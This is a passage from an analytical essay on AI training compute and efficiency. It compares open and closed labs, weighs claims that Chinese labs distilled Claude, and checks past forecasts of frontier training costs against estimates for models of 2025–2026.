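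The accused companies have mostly not responded. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three labs in the first accusation had responded by publication. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June, when Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the company, according to China's state-run Global Times (Chen and Zhang 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that US companies also use (Chen and Li 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). When US officials claimed that Moonshot had used distillation to build a later model, Kimi K3, independent researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence, and some pointed to K3's own technical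 innovations (Shen 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

ByteDance offers a rough comparison. According to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026), its founder reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro is inefficient for its size. We would expect this if distillation explained much of other Chinese labs' low compute figures, but the evidence is a guess about one company.

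A better test may be under way. EconoTimes reports that, according to Anthropic's early results, new safeguards have cut the data distillers get from Claude by 90–99%. If Claude's outputs had been replacing a lot of uncounted compute, the labs that relied on them should now need more compute or fall further behind. They could also switch to another model's outputs. Comparisons of the words that models overuse suggest that DeepSeek once switched from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, though Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such evidence.

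### Scores that flatter open models

Even an open model trained without a teacher can look more efficient than it is if its developer trains for the tests. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to compare less well with closed models on private benchmarks than on public ones, and suggests that open-model developers tune more aggressively for public tests.

Some open models also use more compute to answer. On *OckBench* (2025), a benchmark of how efficiently models reason, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 82.5% accuracy with 83,600 tokens, while GPT-5.4 reached 82.0% with 3,200, or 26 times fewer. The gap in operations is smaller, because V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters. The two would use the same number of operations per answer if GPT-5.4 had about 340 billion active parameters, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size.

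### Inefficient labs of both kinds

"Closed labs" and "open labs" are also poor categories, because efficiency varies so much within each. These are Epoch AI's figures.

| Model | Type | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | Open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142.2 |
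| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated version | Open | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute as K2.5, and Grok 4 took 86 times as much, so the comparison changes almost eightfold depending on the closed lab chosen. Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. A forecaster who took Grok as typical would have concluded that closed labs were extremely inefficient. Efficiency also varies among open models. DeepSeek-V3 roughly equaled Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with an eleventh of the compute.

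The closed figures in the table are also much less certain than the open ones. Epoch AI labels the Grok 4 and GPT-5 figures "Speculative".

### What a four-month lag means

Epoch AI measured how far the best open models trailed the best closed ones between January 1 and May 28, 2026, a comparison that needs no compute figures. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

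An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, estimated a lag of three months. The lag is longer on narrower tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting this research, gives 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, both from autumn 2026. Tuning for public tests and closed labs' unreleased models would both make the four-month figure too short.

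The lag depends on compute as well as efficiency, so a short lag doesn't by itself show similar efficiency. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best models gained about 0.55 a year, so four months of progress is about 0.18. With their slope of 0.168, a gain of that size takes about 3 times as much effective compute (exp(0.18 ÷ 0.168)).

The gap in points gives a larger figure. GPT-4 and GPT-5 have scores on both scales, and comparing them shows that 8 points on one is worth about 0.35 on the other, or 8 times as much effective compute. The two results differ partly because a statistical tie counts as catching up in the four-month figure. Each result is the product of a compute ratio and an efficiency ratio, which can't be separated using the lag.

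| Closed lab's training compute, relative to the open lab's | Closed lab's efficiency advantage, if the gap is 3× | Closed lab's efficiency advantage, if the gap is 8× |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3× | 8× |
| 3× | 1× | 2.7× |
| 10× | 0.3× | 0.8× |
| 30× | 0.1× | 0.3× |

A value below 1 means the open lab is more efficient. If closed labs' best models of early 2026 took ten times as much compute as K2.5, or about as much as GPT-5 is estimated to have used, the lag is consistent with open labs being slightly or substantially more efficient, counting any help from distillation. If they took no more than K2.5, the same lag means closed labs have far better methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the figures that would show which is true.

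The lag in months also depends on how fast the leading labs improve. If they made no progress for half a year while open developers kept improving, the lag could disappear without any change in anyone's training efficiency.

### R1 against o1

People most often compare two early reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1. R1 roughly matched o1, and its updated version scores 142.2 on the index to o1's 142.8. Epoch AI puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1, in a "speculative guesstimate", at 4 × 10²⁵. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that DeepSeek was ten times as efficient.

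The o1 figure assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute for later training, so it is essentially Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, 3.8 × 10²⁵. Epoch derived that estimate from GPT-4o's benchmark scores and curves fitted largely to open models. Much of the tenfold gap therefore reflects the difference between DeepSeek and other open developers, and is weak evidence about OpenAI. The other estimates for GPT-4o range from 4.7 × 10²⁴ for a mixture-of-experts model to 1.8 × 10²⁶ from the available hardware, which would put the gap between 1.2× and 45×.

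Even if the tenfold gap is right, o1's release four months before R1 accounts for a factor of 1.6, assuming training efficiency improves 4× a year. If DeepSeek also cut its compute threefold by training on stronger models' outputs, as some analysts suspect, OpenAI used only about twice the compute it needed. Overtraining GPT-4o to make it cheap to run could explain that twofold gap.

### The case for and against near-equal efficiency

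Closed labs can read everything open developers publish and also have their own secret methods, so apart from mistakes, they should get at least as much capability from the same compute. Their secrets don't seem to last long, though. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. By Epoch AI's rough figures, the academics used about half the compute, though their system was less accurate (80% against 90% on one measure). Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, and researchers take methods with them when they change jobs.

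gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025, also shows no sign of a large advantage. By Epoch AI's figures, it took about as much compute as Qwen3-235B, released the same summer, and scored five points lower. However, OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away.

The best evidence from a closed lab is Amodei's statement that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which implies 1.2 to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adjusting DeepSeek-V3's compute for its later date and for Amodei's factor of 2 in quality gives 1.5 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP as the compute needed to match Sonnet with the published methods of its time. After these adjustments, Anthropic was 0.5 to 1.8 times as efficient as DeepSeek.

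The same numbers can support the view that closed labs get more capability from the same compute. If distillation cut the compute DeepSeek needed by a factor of 3, Anthropic's advantage becomes 1.4× to 5×. Any tuning DeepSeek did for public benchmarks would make it larger. Closed labs also have more compute for experiments and, according to Epoch AI, pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. Companies with a lot of compute made most of the largest discoveries, including the Transformer and reasoning models.

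This evidence best fits a private advantage of 1× to 5× for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the lower half of that range seems more likely for models that competitors soon matched. xAI's advantage may have been well below 1×.

That range comes from models trained with at most a few times 10²⁵ FLOP, and it may not hold for larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with compute, and they extrapolate that it reaches 352× for a typical notable training run of 2023. A secret method whose advantage grew in the same way would help a closed lab little on a model the size of Kimi K2.5 but a lot on one the size of Grok 4, which took 86 times as much compute.

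## How well have forecasts of frontier training costs held up?

Forecasts of what future models will cost depend partly on efficiency estimates. These estimates aren't enough on their own, because a lab that halves the compute a model needs can either save the money or use it to train a better model. A forecaster also has to predict which choice labs will make.

### Two costs that move in opposite directions

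Suppose that each year spending on the largest training run grows by a factor s, the number of FLOP a dollar buys grows by a factor h, and training efficiency improves by a factor e. Then:

training compute of the largest run grows by s × h

effective compute of the largest run grows by s × h × e

cost of matching today's best model falls by h × e

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated s at 2.4 and took h to be 1.38 from past prices of graphics chips. This example uses Amodei's guess of 4 for e and starts from a $500 million training run.

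| Years from now | Cost of the largest run | Cost of matching today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | $500 million |
| 1 | $1.2 billion | $91 million |
| 2 | $2.9 billion | $16 million |

The efficiency estimate changes only the last column. If e were 10, matching today's model in two years would cost $2.6 million, but the largest run would still cost $2.9 billion. However, e does determine how capable that $2.9 billion model will be.

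The growth rates should also agree, but Cottier and colleagues' figures imply that the compute of the largest runs grows 3.3× a year, while Epoch AI estimates 5×. Part of the gap arises because h covers only 32-bit arithmetic and so excludes the one-time gains from shorter number formats. The two estimates also cover different periods.

### The largest runs of 2026

Forecasts of frontier training costs are hard to check because the public has only outside estimates for most of the largest recent models. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A month later, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian edition of a New York Times article, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP. It also gives 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, which is Epoch AI's number, so the GPT-6 figure is probably an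 outside estimate too.

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.6 billion at 35% utilization and $2 per H100-hour. The cost ranges from $1.2 billion at $1.50 per hour to $2.4 billion at $3. If half the operations were reinforcement learning at 12.5% utilization, the midpoint of Denain and Wu's main range, the run would cost about $3 billion at $2 per hour.

Anthropic gave the first official figure for its current models on December 4, 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

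In a reply on that thread, Nesov argues that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, are probably exceptions that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that Opus 5.5 may be another. He assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. Earlier outside guesses for Mythos were around 10²⁷.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI's estimate |
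| GPT-6 Astra | Nearly 10²⁷ | Bhatia |
| Claude Fable 5 | About 3 × 10²⁶ | Nesov's guess |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10²⁶ | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 | No usable public estimate | – |
| xAI's models after Grok 4 | No usable public estimate | – |

McCandlish also said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though it can't see their data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has an incentive to make this claim because it is preparing to sell shares. But McCandlish used the figure to argue that regulators should lower their compute threshold for large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which he expects would affect Anthropic more than most. A company trying to escape regulation would have argued the opposite, so the figure is probably accurate.

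### The forecasts and their results

Cottier and colleagues forecast costs by extending a trend line and cite a bolder 2024 forecast by Amodei. Others expected GPT-5 to be trained with about 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, continuing the pattern of earlier GPT models. In January 2025, investors sold Nvidia shares after news of DeepSeek's low costs. That April, the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario that includes figures for a fictional leading company's training runs. Epoch AI made a forecast for GPT-6 in September, and its analyst Josh You gave one to Transformer later that year.

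| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | An executive's judgment | A run of nearly $1 billion in 2024 and up to $10 billion by 2026 | About $0.4 billion in 2024 and $1.6 billion in 2026 | Share of spending that goes to one run |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Trend in the cost of 41 models | About $1 billion by the start of 2027 | $0.8–1.6 billion, depending on the accounting | Allowance for experiments |
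| Pattern of earlier GPTs | 100× per generation | 10²⁷ FLOP or more for GPT-5 | About 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Assumption that the next flagship would be the largest model |
| Nvidia's sellers, January 2025 | DeepSeek's reported costs | Less spending on chips | Spending kept growing | Assumption that labs would keep the savings |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Scenario | A public model with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ by then | Timing |
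| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Limits on reinforcement learning | GPT-6 takes more compute than GPT-4.5 | 2 to 9 times as much | Nothing so far |
| Josh You, late 2025 | Chip counts | No pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027 | None known | Nothing so far |

### A trend line that held for the most expensive models

Cottier and colleagues studied models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out, from late 2015 to the end of 2023. They estimated the cost of each model's final training run by adding the value the chips lost during the run to the cost of electricity. For GPT-4, this came to $40 million. If that cost grew at their estimated rate of 2.4× a year from March 2023, the largest run would cost about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. Their 90% interval for the growth rate, 2.0× to 2.9×, gives a range of $0.6 billion to $2.3 billion.

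They also priced the runs at cloud rental rates, which gave costs about twice as high on average and growth of 2.5× a year. That version is easier to check, because most later estimates use rental prices. Starting from SemiAnalysis's $63 million for GPT-4, it gives:

| Model | Released | Trend | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $380 million | $390 million ($130 million to $1.2 billion) |
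| Grok 4 | July 2025 | $530 million | About $500 million |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | $1.7 billion by October | $1.6 billion ($1.2 billion to $2.4 billion) |

The match is partly luck, since the highest cost estimate for GPT-4.5 is nine times the lowest. It also depends on choosing the most expensive model each time. GPT-5 probably cost $110 million to $220 million, at most about a third of the trend's figure for August 2025. A Claude model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization would cost about $160 million, a tenth of the trend's figure for late 2026.

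Epoch AI noted the same split in 2025. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its training compute, whereas growth of 5× a year would have meant 56 times as much. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than rivals' best models.

The 2024 paper's assumption about compute used before the final run has held up worst. For GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models, Cottier and colleagues assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute, including for projects it never released, as on its final runs. Using the paper's multiplier to estimate that research budget from the final runs would have given far too low a figure.

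The estimate of computing hardware's share of development costs has held up better. It was 47–64% for those four models, counting staff equity as a cost. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft fell within that range, at 55% of its research and development expense in 2025.

### Amodei's billion-dollar runs

Amodei predicted in 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. The largest run of 2024 was probably GPT-4.5, at around $390 million. Amodei's own company, Anthropic, spent far less on each model. The writer Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison, reported that Anthropic told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model.

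At $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization, the $10 billion in the longer forecast would buy about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on all its computing in the first half of 2026, so it could not have trained a $10 billion model in those six months.

Amodei's numbers look much more accurate as predictions of what training clusters cost to buy. Cottier and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the amount they counted toward the cost of the training run. At $30,000 each, the 40,000 to 100,000 H100s used for GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.2 billion to $3 billion. The largest AI data center Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, has a capital cost of about $35 billion. Amodei may therefore have meant the cost of clusters, although Cottier and colleagues took him to mean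 the cost of a training run.

His figures also match companies' current total spending. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research in 2025, and Anthropic's computing bill reached nearly $10 billion in one quarter of 2026. Labs raised about as much money as he expected and spent it on experiments, data generation, many smaller runs and serving customers.

### Why DeepSeek didn't reduce spending

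After DeepSeek trained a strong model with little compute, investors sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 because they wrongly assumed that labs would buy fewer chips. Amodei argued in an essay that month that companies would buy more, because a more capable model is worth so much to them that they put any savings into training a better one.

Spending since then supports him. Anthropic's computing expense in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times that of a year earlier. Microsoft planned to invest $80 billion in AI data centers in 2025, and Google's parent company raised its planned capital spending to $85 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported in June 2026 that, by the third quarter, five large cloud companies were on course to be spending more on capital projects than their operations brought in. The AI computing capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year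 since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

DeepSeek followed the same path. Its reported infrastructure spending in the first seven months of 2026 was about nine times its total for 2025.

Greater efficiency has lowered the cost of a given level of capability. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of AI at a given level of performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. An investor who predicted that fall could still have lost money by betting against chip sales.

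### The GPT-5 surprise and the return to larger runs

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, so a hundredfold increase would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10²⁷. Transformer used the round number 10²⁷. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵, which is 15 to 30 times less than those two figures. It is also well below the 1.1 to 4.9 × 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had probably hoped to call GPT-5.

Forecasters had assumed that the best way to improve a model was to pre-train a larger one. Reinforcement learning changed that in late 2024, and for a while it gave large gains for very little compute. OpenAI has since published figures that support this explanation. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pre-training loss, or prediction error, of its models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied in kind, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.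 机器之心 gives these figures, with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text much better than o3, but its capability score is 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly identical losses, which supports Epoch AI's assumption that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also share a loss of 0.279, while their scores rise from 130 to 140.5.

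In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the reversal would be temporary, because OpenAI was adding many more chips and because it doubted that reinforcement learning could keep growing so fast once it took a large share of the training budget. It expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good data or training tasks could prevent this.

If Bhatia's figure is right, GPT-6 Astra took 2 to 9 times as much compute as GPT-4.5, so the forecast was correct. But compute did not return to the old pattern of growing 100-fold with each generation. GPT-6 Astra took about 50 times as much as GPT-4, whereas two such increases would have meant 10,000 times as much. That is growth of about 2.9× a year, compared with Epoch AI's long-run trend of 5×.

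AI 2027's forecast was less than a year too early. The scenario has the leading company releasing a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025 and building data centers that could train one with 10²⁸. The number of chips alone doesn't explain the delay, because at 35% utilization, OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁷ operations in about 19 days. But OpenAI also needed those chips for customers and experiments.

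Josh You expected no pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027. GPT-6 Astra's total comes close, but if it includes reinforcement learning, its pre-training took less. The forecast may hold partly because Anthropic delayed a run that Nesov guesses will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a decision no cost model would have included. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pre-training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment.

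### Errors about spending and errors about efficiency

Amodei, the Nvidia sellers and AI 2027 were mostly wrong about how much labs would spend, or how much of that spending would go into one run at a given time. Estimates of Claude's training compute were wrong because analysts overestimated how many operations each model took, even though Anthropic's total spending was roughly known.

Nesov's correction shows where such an error can come from. For the Claude Opus 4 series, he had combined a model size inferred from Anthropic's prices with a ratio of training tokens to active parameters taken from experiments on open models. He revised both after Anthropic's announcement.

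| Input | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

The last row follows from 6 × ratio × parameters². Halving the ratio halves the compute, and the smaller model size cuts it by another factor of 2.1. Nesov lowered the size because he now thinks Anthropic's chips reach about 40% of their potential when serving customers, down from his earlier estimate of 60–70%. Serving each parameter then costs more, so the same price implies a smaller model. He chose the new inputs to fit the announcement, so they are not independent evidence for it.

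Labs also disagree about how much future models will depend on large runs. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, because better methods now drive most progress. But he calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. If Kaplan is right, the cost of a frontier training run could stop rising while research budgets keep growing. OpenAI's reported GPT-6 figure and Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next model both suggest that the cost of a run will keep rising.

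Better pre-training doesn't improve capability at a steady rate either. METR found that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, while scores on the capability index have not accelerated nearly as much. A forecaster who measured efficiency only by pre-training loss would have expected a much larger gain in capability.

### What open-model data alone would have predicted

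Forecasts based only on open models would have done well on the cost of mid-sized closed models. After adjusting for date and quality, DeepSeek-V3 implies that matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 1.5 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about $24 million to $34 million at $2 per H100-hour. Anthropic's statements about 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet are consistent with that estimate. DeepSeek's R1 was also a sign of the GPT-5 reversal seven months in advance, because it matched o1 after a small amount of reinforcement learning on an existing model.

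The same forecaster would have badly underestimated the largest runs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took a quarter of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out almost two years earlier, so open models gave little reason to expect the largest runs to grow. But GPT-6 Astra took about 26 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. Open developers' published compute reflects what those companies could afford, and isn't evidence of OpenAI's or xAI's budgets.

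Estimating a top model's compute from its capability would have led to the opposite error. Kimi K2.5, trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in January 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November. If each 8 points takes 8 times as much effective compute, as the slope from the Llama families implies, Fable 5.2 would have needed about 800 times as much effective compute as Kimi K2.5. Ten months of efficiency gains at 4× a year would reduce the ratio in actual training compute to about 260, which puts Fable 5.2 at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

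That is five times Nesov's figure for Fable 5, though he thinks Fable 5.2 is the same model with more training, so the real gap is probably smaller. The full gap would close if Anthropic's training were 5× more efficient than published methods. But the slope comes from Llama models that Meta trained before large-scale reinforcement learning, and less extra compute may now produce the same gain.
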